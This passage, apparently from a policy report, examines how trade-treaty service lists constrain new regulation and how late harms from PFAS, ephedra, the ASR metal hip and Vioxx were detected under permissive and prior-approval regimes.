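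The NDRC argues that new fields should be left off the list because their technology changes quickly and their development is hard to predict, which makes traditional licensing a poor fit. This is plausible, since officials who license too early may write conditions for a version of the product that soon disappears. But the same facts make supervision after entry harder, and the NDRC says much more about removing barriers to new industries than about how it would detect harm from them.

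### Treaty lists and the ratchet

A treaty list works differently because other governments can enforce it. Under the negative-list approach, a treaty's obligations apply to every service unless a country has listed an exception, or "reservation". The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), between Canada, Mexico and the United States, took this approach and became the model for many later treaties on services and investment.

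The obligations mostly concern discrimination. A country must treat suppliers from its treaty partners no worse than its own (national treatment) and no worse than those from any third country (most-favoured-nation treatment). It may not require a foreign supplier to open a local office before selling across the border. For investors, it may not impose certain performance requirements, such as buying local goods, or dictate the nationality of senior managers. Many safety rules apply equally to everyone and don't conflict with these obligations.

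NAFTA's Annex I held each country's reservations, a list of existing laws that broke an obligation but that the country could keep (OAS's copy of the annex, *North American Free Trade Agreement*). The United States, for instance, listed a restriction on atomic energy. Slides by UNCTAD (2015) call Annex I a "stand-still" schedule because a country that lists a measure commits itself not to make the sector more restrictive.

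A ratchet goes one step further. Let r(t) be the restrictiveness of a listed measure after its t-th amendment, with r(0) the level when the treaty took effect. A plain standstill requires

r(t) ≤ r(0)

while a ratchet requires

r(t) ≤ r(t − 1)

Suppose a country lists a 49% limit on foreign ownership of its telecoms companies, then voluntarily raises the limit to 75% some years later. Under a standstill it may return to 49% whenever it wishes, but under a ratchet it may not, because each relaxation becomes the new minimum level of openness.

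As discussed earlier, Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could reverse. Under a ratchet, a government that relaxes a covered measure cannot reverse that choice, even if harm appears later. A cautious government might respond by never relaxing a listed restriction, even as an experiment, which is the opposite of what the treaty's drafters wanted.

Annex II let a country reserve sectors or activities in which it could keep its existing restrictions and also "adopt new or more restrictive" ones, in the words of Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*. The ratchet did not apply to these reservations. Treaties of this type also contain general exceptions for measures that serve certain public purposes, whatever the annexes say. A government can therefore protect a rule by listing it, reserving the whole sector, or relying on an exception if another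 country complains.

### A new service that no reservation covers

Suppose that companies abroad begin to operate home-care robots over the internet, a service that did not exist when the countries signed the treaty. The treaty's obligations apply to the service from the start. Annex I does not help the government, because there was no existing rule to list. Annex II helps only if the government had reserved a category broad enough to include the service, such as social services. Otherwise, the government's options depend on the kind of rule it wants.

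| Rule for remote care robots | Position if no reservation applies |
|---|---|
| Every operator, domestic or foreign, must pass a safety test and carry insurance | Generally allowed |
| A foreign operator must have an office in the country | Breaks the ban on local-presence requirements |
| Only domestic companies may operate | Breaks national treatment |
| Nobody may operate | Allowed under a pure non-discrimination rule, but may break a promise of market access |

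The first row covers much of what a safety regulator normally wants. The second row is a bigger problem than it looks, because a regulator who expects late harm has good reason to require a local office, where inspectors can go and which injured people can sue. If a service is supplied entirely from abroad, the treaty could prevent the government from requiring one unless it persuaded a tribunal that an exception applied.

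A government could avoid the problem by reserving all future services as a class, if its partners agreed. But its negotiators have to think of this before a new service exists, and each broad reservation gives up some of the openness the treaty was meant to secure.

### Positive lists and US–Gambling

A positive list should be safer, because it commits a country only to the sectors it names. The main example is the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A member that has not committed to letting foreign suppliers set up in a sector does not have to admit them, according to a WTO paper, though it must still treat all other members alike. The European Union uses the same approach in its agreement with Central America, under which cross-border services missing from the list are "not committed". Once a member lists a sector under GATS, however, it must write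 down any limits it wants to keep, so each listed sector contains a small negative list.

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. In the 1990s, the United States had committed itself to open a category called "other recreational services (except sporting)" (quoted in *USA*, 2007, a blog post that reproduces a summary of the case). The United States appealed partly on the ground that it had never made a commitment on gambling (USTR, *Appellant Submission of the United States of America*).

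The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States on this point, finding that the category included gambling and betting (*United States*, 2005). The wording and its context did not settle the question, so the judges turned to two documents from the original negotiations, a classification of services and a set of guidelines for writing commitments. Because the United States had listed no limits for the category, its complete ban on remote supply counted as a quota of zero, which broke its promise of market access. A ban can therefore break a GATS commitment even if it applies equally to everybody.

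In its defence, the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that the three federal laws were necessary to protect public morals and order, according to a law firm's note, DWW's *WTO online gambling dispute update*. But it could not justify how another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, treated foreign and domestic bookmakers differently in remote betting on horse races. The dispute continued until at least December 2007, when WTO arbitrators issued a report on it.

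Positive lists can still offer some protection against unforeseen activities. Gambling was thousands of years old when the United States made its commitment, and only the method of delivery was new. The American negotiators could have excluded it with one more word, as they did with sport. The case shows that a broad category on a positive list can take in new ways of supplying an old service, so the drafting may matter more than the type of list. In light of the case, Joost Pauwelyn, a law professor and former WTO legal officer, urged every member to re-read its commitments and, where necessary, renegotiate them, warning that otherwise "more surprises lie just around the corner".

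### Do treaty commitments deter new rules?

Critics of trade treaties go further and argue that such commitments discourage governments from regulating at all. An analysis of a leaked draft on financial services, republished by OpEdNews (2014), warned that a standstill would stop governments from introducing new restrictions and that a ratchet might lock in each relaxation. Harms in finance can appear late, so a government that relaxed its rules in a boom could be unable to tighten them when the losses came.

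The mechanism is real, and US–Gambling gives the argument some support. In that case, a very small country challenged long-standing criminal laws of the United States, and the outcome depended on a phrase that American officials had not understood to cover gambling. A government with fewer lawyers might well drop a proposed rule rather than defend it for years, even if it would have won.

But treaties leave governments more room than the critics suggest. The draft's standstill would have applied to discrimination against foreign suppliers, not to a capital requirement that binds every bank equally. Annex II reservations allow stricter rules in whole sectors. In a newer agreement, described in WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*, some WTO members accept that governments will go on licensing services and ask them to use objective and transparent criteria. Even in US–Gambling,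 the judges accepted the moral purpose of the American laws. The United States lost because of unequal treatment in one part of the market, which it could have fixed by applying the same rule to its own bookmakers.

Neither side has shown how often trade commitments deter regulation. Dispute records cover only rules that governments adopted and then defended, not those that officials quietly abandoned. Officials' statements are not much better as evidence, because a minister who never wanted a rule may use trade law as an excuse. A fair test would compare how soon governments regulated one new service in countries with and without a commitment covering it, allowing for differences in wealth, politics and market size.

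Until somebody does this on a large scale, the safest conclusion is that treaty commitments raise the legal risk only of particular measures, chiefly unequal treatment of foreigners, local-office requirements and, where a country has promised market access, bans. They do much less to stop a government from setting the same safety standards for everyone. How far they limit a government's response to a late harm therefore depends on whether such standards are enough to control it or whether, as with white asbestos, the government eventually needs a ban.

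## How were late harms found in products sold without proof of safety?

Before a government can ban a harmful product, someone has to notice the harm and prove it to the standard the law sets. American law has long let industrial chemicals, dietary supplements and many medical devices be sold without proof that they are safe. One product from each group is unusually well documented: the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, the slimming supplement ephedra, and a metal hip implant called the ASR.

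### A chemicals law that needed evidence to get evidence

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most chemicals other than drugs, food additives and pesticides. Congress had argued about it since 1971. According to *Toxic Substances*, a history by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Alumni Association, it passed only after a number of compromises. The Act required the EPA to list the chemicals already in commerce. Those on the first list, usually put at about 62,000, were grandfathered, meaning they could stay on the market without review. *EPA's Efforts to Identify and Control Harmful Chemicals in Use*, a 1984 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, counted nearly 60,000 chemicals in use and about 1,000 new ones proposed each year. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA before production but did not have to test it first.

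To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", which the agency believed required an extensive cost-benefit analysis, and it had to choose the least burdensome remedy. Even to order a company to run tests, it first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. The EPA therefore needed some data on a chemical before it could require more, which made little-studied chemicals harder to regulate.

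By 2009 the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals under the Act, according to GAO testimony that year. In 1989 it issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen that much of the world was banning, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence". This suggests that the low number doesn't simply mean few chemicals are dangerous. If the EPA could not ban asbestos, it had little chance of restricting a chemical whose effects were still uncertain.

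### PFAS, from company files to water limits

PFAS are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down. Manufacturers have sold them since the 1940s for non-stick pans, fabric treatments, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two best-studied are PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon, and PFOS, which 3M made.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared published research with 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained while suing DuPont. By 1970 companies knew that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". 3M's researchers found PFOS and PFOA in fish during the 1970s, according to the medical review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, and DuPont learned early on that one of its plants might contaminate local drinking water.

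Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community did. That is fair for proof of harm in humans, but their own history of the research includes earlier public warnings. In 1980 3M's medical director published a study showing that fluorochemicals built up in workers' blood, though he reported no ill effects. By the late 1980s, independent researchers who had seen liver damage in animals wrote that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk". The response lag depends heavily on which of these events counts as the first credible warning. The documents they studied came from a plaintiff's lawyer, so damaging ones are probably over-represented.

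| Possible starting point | Date | Years until federal drinking-water limits (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents describe toxicity | 1970 | 54 |
| Independent researchers warn of a severe risk | Late 1980s | About 35 |
| First lawsuit against DuPont | 1998 | 26 |
| Scientific panel links PFOA to human disease | 2011 | 13 |

The late 1980s fit the European Commission's test best, because credible scientists gave the warning and a regulator could have read their work. But the evidence was mixed. A 1993 study of workers found no excess deaths from liver disease, and a 1996 study funded by 3M found abnormal liver enzymes but no clinical illness. Outside researchers also had trouble tracing PFOA through the body, because until at least 1990 they could not buy a radioactively labelled version. Under the 1976 Act, findings like these would probably not have supported a ban.

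In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia cattle farmer, sued DuPont over more than 7,100 tons of PFOA-laced sludge, and the case broke the deadlock by forcing the company to hand over its files. In 2004 the EPA used that evidence to accuse DuPont of breaking the Act's one rule aimed at this problem, the duty to report substantial risks. DuPont settled for $16.45 million, including money for environmental projects. That was roughly six days of its revenue from PFOA, which was about $1 billion a year, and a penalty that small gives a company little reason to report bad news about a profitable product.

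Litigation also produced the proof of harm in humans. Residents near the plant sued, and the settlement paid for an independent panel and a health survey of about 69,000 people. From 2011 the panel linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The local contamination was a disaster for the residents, but it gave researchers large differences in exposure to study, which are hard to find elsewhere. More than 90% of pregnant women in the United States have PFOA and PFOS in their bodies, so a study of the general population has almost no unexposed people for comparison.

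Binding limits took longer still. In 2002 the EPA required companies to notify it before resuming certain uses of chemicals related to PFOS, but 3M was already phasing those out. In 2016 the agency issued a non-binding recommendation that drinking water contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS. Its interim advice of 2022 lowered the level for PFOA to 0.004 parts per trillion, a 17,500-fold reduction. States sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. New Jersey based its limit for PFOS on damage to the immune system, while the EPA considered those data too uncertain to use, according to *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water*.

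Congress amended the chemicals Act in 2016. The EPA now judges whether a risk is unreasonable without weighing costs, no longer has to prove that its remedy is the least burdensome, and can order tests more easily. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, which is close to requiring prior approval. The Act requires the EPA to have at least 20 full evaluations of existing chemicals under way at a time, and each takes about three years. At that minimum pace, evaluating 60,000 chemicals would take 9,000 years, although most of them probably don't need a full evaluation. The EPA used the amended Act to ban white asbestos in 2024, 33 years after the court had struck down its earlier rule.

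The first federal limits on PFAS in drinking water, also from 2024, were set under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act. They allow 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS and also cover four other PFAS. Water suppliers had until 2029 to comply. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to extend the deadline to 2031 and withdraw the limits for the other four. Suppliers must also pay to remove the PFAS unless litigation shifts the cost to manufacturers, as it partly did in 2023, when 3M agreed to pay water systems at least $10.3 billion.

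Nobody caught the harms of PFAS in time by the standard used for the other cases. American manufacturers phased out PFOS by 2002 and PFOA by the end of 2015, but the chemicals remain in soil, water and people.

### Ephedra and the burden of proof

Ephedra leaves the body within a day or so, and doctors had known for decades that its main active ingredient, ephedrine, raises the heart rate and blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still took about nine years to ban ephedra, although regulators usually cope well with a familiar mechanism of harm.

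The main reason was the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which lets companies sell supplements without approval. A company must notify the FDA before selling a supplement with a new ingredient, but ephedra was exempt because it was already on the market. To remove a supplement, the FDA must prove every element of its case, including that the product presents a significant or unreasonable risk when customers follow the label.

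The FDA opened its file on ephedra in 1995, according to the docket number of its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), and that is a reasonable date for the first credible warning. By June 1997 the agency had received more than 800 reports of illness and injury, including heart attacks and strokes. It proposed to cap the dose and forbid combinations with other stimulants such as caffeine. In 1999 Congress's auditors agreed that the reports justified concern but criticized the proposed dose limit, which rested on only 13 of them. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000.

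Even a large number of injury reports may not show whether a product is harmful. Suppose that ten million people take a supplement for a year, and that one in 10,000 of them would have a stroke that year without it. About 1,000 users will have a stroke even if the supplement is harmless, and about 1,500 will if it raises the risk by half. But a regulator sees only the cases that somebody reports. If it receives 50 reports, they could be 5% of 1,000 strokes or 3.3% of 1,500, and it cannot tell which from the reports alone. An individual report is persuasive only if the injury is very unusual or follows the dose within minutes.

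Manufacturers had more information than the FDA did. In 2002 the largest seller, Metabolife, gave the agency more than 13,000 complaints from customers. Companies had no general duty to pass on such complaints until 2006, when Congress required them to report serious injuries.

Clinical trials could not settle whether ephedra was safe either. A 2003 RAND Corporation review commissioned by the government found that ephedra produced modest short-term weight loss and roughly two to three times the risk of symptoms such as palpitations, nausea and anxiety. The trials recorded no deaths or heart attacks, but even combined, they were too small to detect a serious harm that affected fewer than about one user in a thousand. The month the review was published, a professional baseball player, Steve Bechler, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. His death added little statistical evidence but drew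 far more public attention than the earlier reports had.

The FDA then stopped trying to show at what dose ephedra became dangerous. It argued instead that a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the benefit, as SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Ephedra Banned, Other Supplements to Follow?* (2004) reports. Because ephedra's benefit was so small, the agency could make its case from the combination of what doctors already knew about the drug, published studies and injury reports. On 30 December 2003 it advised consumers to stop using ephedra immediately and wrote to more than 60 companies, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Bans Sale of Ephedra* (2004). The ban took effect in April 2004, after a court declined two manufacturers' request to suspend it immediately. A judge in Utah later rejected the FDA's reasoning for low doses, but an appeals court restored the ban in full in 2006.

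The FDA had most of the pharmacological evidence in 1995, so it could perhaps have made this argument years earlier. But it was applying a new law that no court had yet interpreted, and the Utah ruling shows that it risked losing. The ban quickly stopped further injuries because it ended exposure, but it could not help people who had already had a stroke. By then, ephedra had also lost most of its popularity as a slimming aid.

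### A hip with 95 ancestors

Since 1976 the FDA has been able to require clinical evidence before a company sells a high-risk medical device. But a company can avoid that requirement by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that hip implants in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket entered the market this way, and that more than 500,000 Americans received them.

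The ASR XL, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, was cleared for sale on the basis of its similarity to earlier devices. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced the chain of clearances behind it through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each device in such a chain may closely resemble the one before it while the last has little in common with the first. In that case, a long safety record for the earliest devices is little evidence that the newest one is safe.

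Metal-on-metal hips fail slowly. The surfaces rub together and release cobalt and chromium, which can damage the surrounding tissue until the patient needs a second operation, called a revision. One such hip, the ASR, came in two versions. One was for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of removing it. The other, the ASR XL, used the same kind of socket in a conventional hip replacement. Australian surgeons used both versions, while Americans received the XL.

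### How Australia's registry found it

The Australian Orthopaedic Association National Joint Replacement Registry (AOANJRR) has collected data since 1999. Theatre staff fill in a form at every hip or knee replacement, naming the exact components, and send the forms in each month. The registry checks the forms against state health department records and links each revision to the original operation. By the end of 2006 it covered 289 hospitals and 332,700 procedures.

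To compare implants that surgeons began to use in different years, the registry counts component-years. One implant that stays in one patient for one year contributes one component-year. The revision rate is

revisions ÷ component-years × 100

AOANJRR's *Annual Report* (2007) gives these figures for the resurfacing version of the ASR and its main rival, the BHR. The last row is calculated from the registry's totals.

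| Device | Implanted | Revisions | Component-years | Revisions per 100 component-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 753 | 31 | 1,042 | 3.0 |
| BHR | 6,773 | 166 | 19,585 | 0.8 |
| All resurfacing devices except the ASR | 8,190 | 216 | 21,919 | 1.0 |

The registry screens every component automatically. It singles out a device if its revision rate is more than twice that of its group and if chance alone would produce so many revisions less than 5% of the time. (There must also be at least ten operations, or at least two revisions and a failure rate of 75% or more.) If the ASR had performed like the other resurfacing devices, its expected number of revisions would have been

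1,042 × 216 / 21,919 ≈ 10.3

Surgeons had actually carried out 31. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, a count that high would occur by chance about one time in seven million.

That comparison overstates the ASR's risk. Revisions are most common in the first year after surgery, and most ASR patients had received their implants recently, whereas many BHR patients were already past that year. The registry therefore also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares patients at the same time after their operations, and found it to be 2.18 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2). On that basis, about 14 revisions would be expected at the BHR's rate, and chance would produce 31 or more less than once in 10,000 times. Within two years of the operation, 5.2% of ASR patients had needed a revision, against 2.0% of BHR patients.

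The choice of comparison group also mattered. The screening rule excludes from a group's average any device that makes up more than a quarter of the group, and the BHR made up three quarters. Without the BHR, the average for resurfacing devices rises to 2.4 per 100 component-years, and the ASR is no longer close to twice that figure. The registry, AOANJRR, included the BHR in its published comparison and acknowledged that the BHR's dominance made the newer devices difficult to judge. Several of the newer devices were doing badly at the same time, so a regulator who compared new products only with one another could have concluded that the ASR was fairly normal.

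### Why complaints did not reveal it

Raw complaint counts would have pointed to the wrong device. Surgeons had revised 166 BHR hips and only 31 ASR hips, so the BHR, the better implant, would have looked about five times worse. The ASR's higher revision rate appears only after accounting for how many of each implant were in use and how long patients had had them.

Individual surgeons couldn't see the pattern either. At the ASR's two-year revision rate of 5.2%, a surgeon who followed 20 patients for two years would have had about a 66% chance of seeing at least one revision (1 − 0.948^20). At the BHR's rate of 2.0%, the chance would have been about 33%. One failed hip was therefore weak evidence against the implant, and the surgeon might equally have blamed the patient's bone or the operation. The 31 revisions amounted to about one for every nine hospitals in the registry. Some patients may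 also have gone to a different surgeon for the second operation, so the first might never have heard of the failure.

Another advantage of the registry was that it counted an event chosen in advance. Revisions are easy to identify, and they can be recorded without judging whether the implant caused the patient's pain. But the registry therefore misses harm that does not lead to an operation, such as metal in the blood of a patient who feels well. A study of knee implants states the general point in its title, *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*.

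The 2007 figures also show how a good system can miss a late harm. Australian surgeons used the ASR socket in 939 conventional hip replacements (the ASR XL) during 2006, up from 573 the year before and nearly four times the number of ASR resurfacings. In its most established combination, with the Summit stem, only 0.9% of patients had needed a revision after one year, compared with 1.7% for all cementless hips. According to *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, by 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

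A trial before launch could have exposed the problem with the resurfacing version. By a standard calculation, following about 530 patients in each of two groups for two years would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5.2% and 2.0%. Australia alone had more than 530 ASR patients by the end of 2006, and about 93,000 people worldwide eventually received one of the two versions. For the XL, 110 patients in each group would have been enough to detect the difference at five years, but a much larger trial that stopped after one year might have missed it.

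### From the warning to the withdrawal

The registry repeated its warning in its next report, AOANJRR (2008), which recorded 2.6 revisions per 100 component-years for the ASR and still 0.8 for the BHR. Surgeons had already begun to respond. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* records that the registry's director told a Senate inquiry that use of the resurfacing version fell most in 2007, before the company began extra training for surgeons. An expert group set up by the Australian regulator recommended in December 2009 that the product leave the market, according to Mondaq's *Defective hip replacements implications for doctors and hospitals*. DePuy voluntarily withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

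| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2003 (resurfacing version) | 2005 (XL) |
| First credible warning | 2007 | 2007, from Australia |
| First binding restriction on sale | None before the company withdrew it | 2016, clinical evidence required for metal-on-metal hips |
| End of sales | December 2009 | 2010 |

Strictly, then, the response lag in Australia never ended, although the product was off the market about two years after the warning. Xenophon objected that the regulator's usual practice was to discuss a withdrawal with the company. Such discussions may be faster than a legal battle, but they let the company choose how to explain the decision. A surgeon abroad who read about declining demand would not have learned that the hip was failing, and the United States had no national joint registry at the time.

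A warning without legal force sometimes doesn't change what surgeons do. The registry had identified a hip stem called the Margron as an outlier for several years, with about three times the revision risk of similar stems, but surgeons still implanted 75 of them in 2006. Some caution about acting on these warnings is reasonable, because a system that tests hundreds of combinations will flag a few good ones by chance. One combination made the 2007 list based on eight revisions and a barely statistically significant result. Registry staff therefore review every automatic flag, and *Data Resource Profile* describes an independent panel of surgeons that now examines the flags that remain.

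*Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the registry cost AU$42 million between 1999 and 2022 and produced benefits of AU$434 million. The research team includes people from the registry, and the result depends on a statistical estimate of how many revisions Australia would have had without it. Recalled implants account for only AU$24 million of the benefit, less than the registry cost to run. Most of the benefit came from patients needing fewer revisions, presumably because surgeons read the annual reports and chose better implants.

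### The wider pattern in "Late lessons"

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of case histories contain many delays like these. Decisions in the first volume had to be judged by the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second volume, published in 2013, added 20 case studies, including ones on leaded petrol, tobacco and the pesticide DDT. Its purpose, as quoted by the Nature Institute, was to present cases where "early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken".

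Because its cases were chosen this way, the 2013 volume, like the first, cannot show how often permissive regimes fail, although it did separately examine 88 alleged false alarms. A critic writing for Cambridge Network calls the volume "highly political", which is fair for some of its recommendations but does not affect the dates in its histories.

France responded to tributyltin, a paint additive that keeps barnacles off ships, much faster than the United States responded to leaded petrol. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public. The federal government did not begin to reduce the lead until the 1970s. The damage was largely small losses in many children's intelligence, which no parent could have noticed and nobody was measuring. In France, oysters in Arcachon Bay stopped reproducing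 normally in the late 1970s, and the government restricted tributyltin paint on small boats in 1982. The oyster farmers counted their stock every year, knew what a normal year looked like and lost money when the numbers fell. Their evidence did less to protect waters with no oyster farms, and a worldwide ban took until 2008.

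## Did prior approval do better, and at what cost?

Companies could sell PFAS, ephedra and the ASR hip without first proving them safe, and in each case the harm came to light late. But the permissive default is to blame only if prior approval would have done better. American medicines are a good comparison because they can be sold only after the FDA approves them on the basis of clinical trials.

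Congress built this system in response to disasters. David Graham, then a senior drug-safety official at the FDA, described its history to the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004). In 1938, after a medicine made with antifreeze had killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. Between 1957 and 1961, the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas. In response, Congress tightened the safety tests in 1962 and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

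Thalidomide is the clearest case in which requiring prior approval made a difference. The FDA had not approved the drug, so comparatively few American women took it. But the proof of harm came from countries that had allowed it. An authority that waits can learn from harm in other countries, but it would lose some of that protection if every country waited.

### Later problems with approved medicines

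Prior approval does not eliminate late harm. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They looked for safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications to doctors and patients. By February 2017, 71 of the medicines (32%) had had at least one of these events. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

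Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the one-in-three figure overstates the failure rate. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* names them as Bextra for arthritis, Zelnorm for irritable bowel syndrome and Raptiva for psoriasis. In the other cases, doctors learned to use a drug more carefully and patients kept access to it. The count also depends on how closely the FDA monitors drugs after approval, since a regulator that never checked would record no events.

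Faster approval was not always riskier. Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline, and among those with accelerated approval, a quicker route that accepts early signs of benefit. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. The agency probably decides fastest when the evidence is clear, so these figures don't show what would happen if it spent longer on every drug.

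*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs (69%), at a median of 2.2 years. This rate is not comparable with the 32% for all medicines, because the study also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on a label.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA wider powers to monitor approved drugs and require further studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), checked whether the agency then acted sooner. Within five years of approval, it acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the change and 14.4% of those approved after it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action, after allowing for differences between the drugs. Among drugs that did have an action within five years,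 the median wait fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years, an encouraging result that leaves out every drug whose problems took longer to appear.

The size of the trials explains much of this. Most of the trials the FDA relies on for approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Like fintech sandbox tests, they therefore reveal little about rare or slow injuries.

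### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. More than 80 million people had taken it by 30 September 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The cardiologist Eric Topol describes this history in *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller when a patient had one. A trial could reveal the extra cases only if it was large and long. In the trial that led to the withdrawal, 3.5% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9% on a placebo. By the standard calculation used earlier, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It also has to run long enough, since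 the increase in risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

The FDA had an early warning about Vioxx. In June 2000 it received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. About 0.5% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group, or roughly 20 patients compared with 4. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the results couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them.

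In August 2001 Topol and his colleagues called for a trial designed to settle the question, but neither Merck nor the FDA started one. Merck meanwhile spent more than $100 million a year advertising Vioxx to the public. In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the label. According to Graham, the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

### What patient records added

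Graham had begun a different kind of study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider in California. The researchers used its records on patients who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death and matched each with four other patients of the same age and sex from the same region. They compared which drugs the two groups had been taking.

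The results, published in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005), showed that the odds of a serious heart event were 59% higher with Vioxx than with its main competitor, Celebrex. At high doses they were about 3.6 times as high, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 10.1. Patients on naproxen had no lower risk than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which undermined Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

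Patient records confirmed the danger, but Vioxx was withdrawn because of a trial in 2,600 people with colon polyps, which Merck was running for another purpose. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* calls the trial "an unexpected source" and notes that until then there had been no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials. The Kaiser researchers had presented their findings only a month before the withdrawal. Their data ended in December 2001, but the study took nearly three years to complete.

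In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) asked how soon British patient records could have shown the cardiovascular risk of Vioxx (rofecoxib). They studied 3,210 Vioxx users who later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For each patient, they compared the three months before the event with up to four earlier three-month periods. If Vioxx were harmless, patients should have been taking it about equally often in both. They had taken it in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. Because each patient is compared only with themselves, permanent differences between patients can't distort the result.

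This method gave a statistically significant result with data from the first two years of sales, while a more conventional comparison between different patients needed three. Using the same British records would also have been quicker than waiting for doctors to report suspicious cases, because doctors report fewer than one in ten serious drug reactions.

There are two reasons for caution about the two-year figure. The researchers knew which drug and which injury to look for, whereas a regulator would have to screen many combinations of drugs and injuries and investigate the false alarms. As Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, the method also exaggerates the risk when a drug's use is growing, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in any later period. Use of Vioxx presumably grew fastest in its first two years.

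A quick study of patient records two years after launch, in May 2001, would not have provided the first warning, because the FDA had received the VIGOR results eleven months earlier. But it could have weakened the naproxen explanation more than three years before the withdrawal, because it would not have compared Vioxx with naproxen.

Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. From the Kaiser data, Graham calculated nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the higher risks from Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought 30% to 40% of them were fatal. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential 1.3 million additional cases worldwide, which is the excess in the polyp trial (16 per 1,000) multiplied by 80 million users. That is almost certainly too high, because many users took Vioxx for much less time than the patients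 in the trial.

### After approval, the burden of proof moves

Ephedra also harmed the heart and circulation, and the FDA was responsible for both products, which makes them a useful pair.

| | Vioxx | Ephedra |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for sale | Prior approval | Permissive default |
| First credible warning | June 2000 | 1995 |
| First binding measure | April 2002 (label) | April 2004 (ban) |
| Off the market | September 2004 | April 2004 |
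| Warning to removal | 4 years 3 months | About 9 years |

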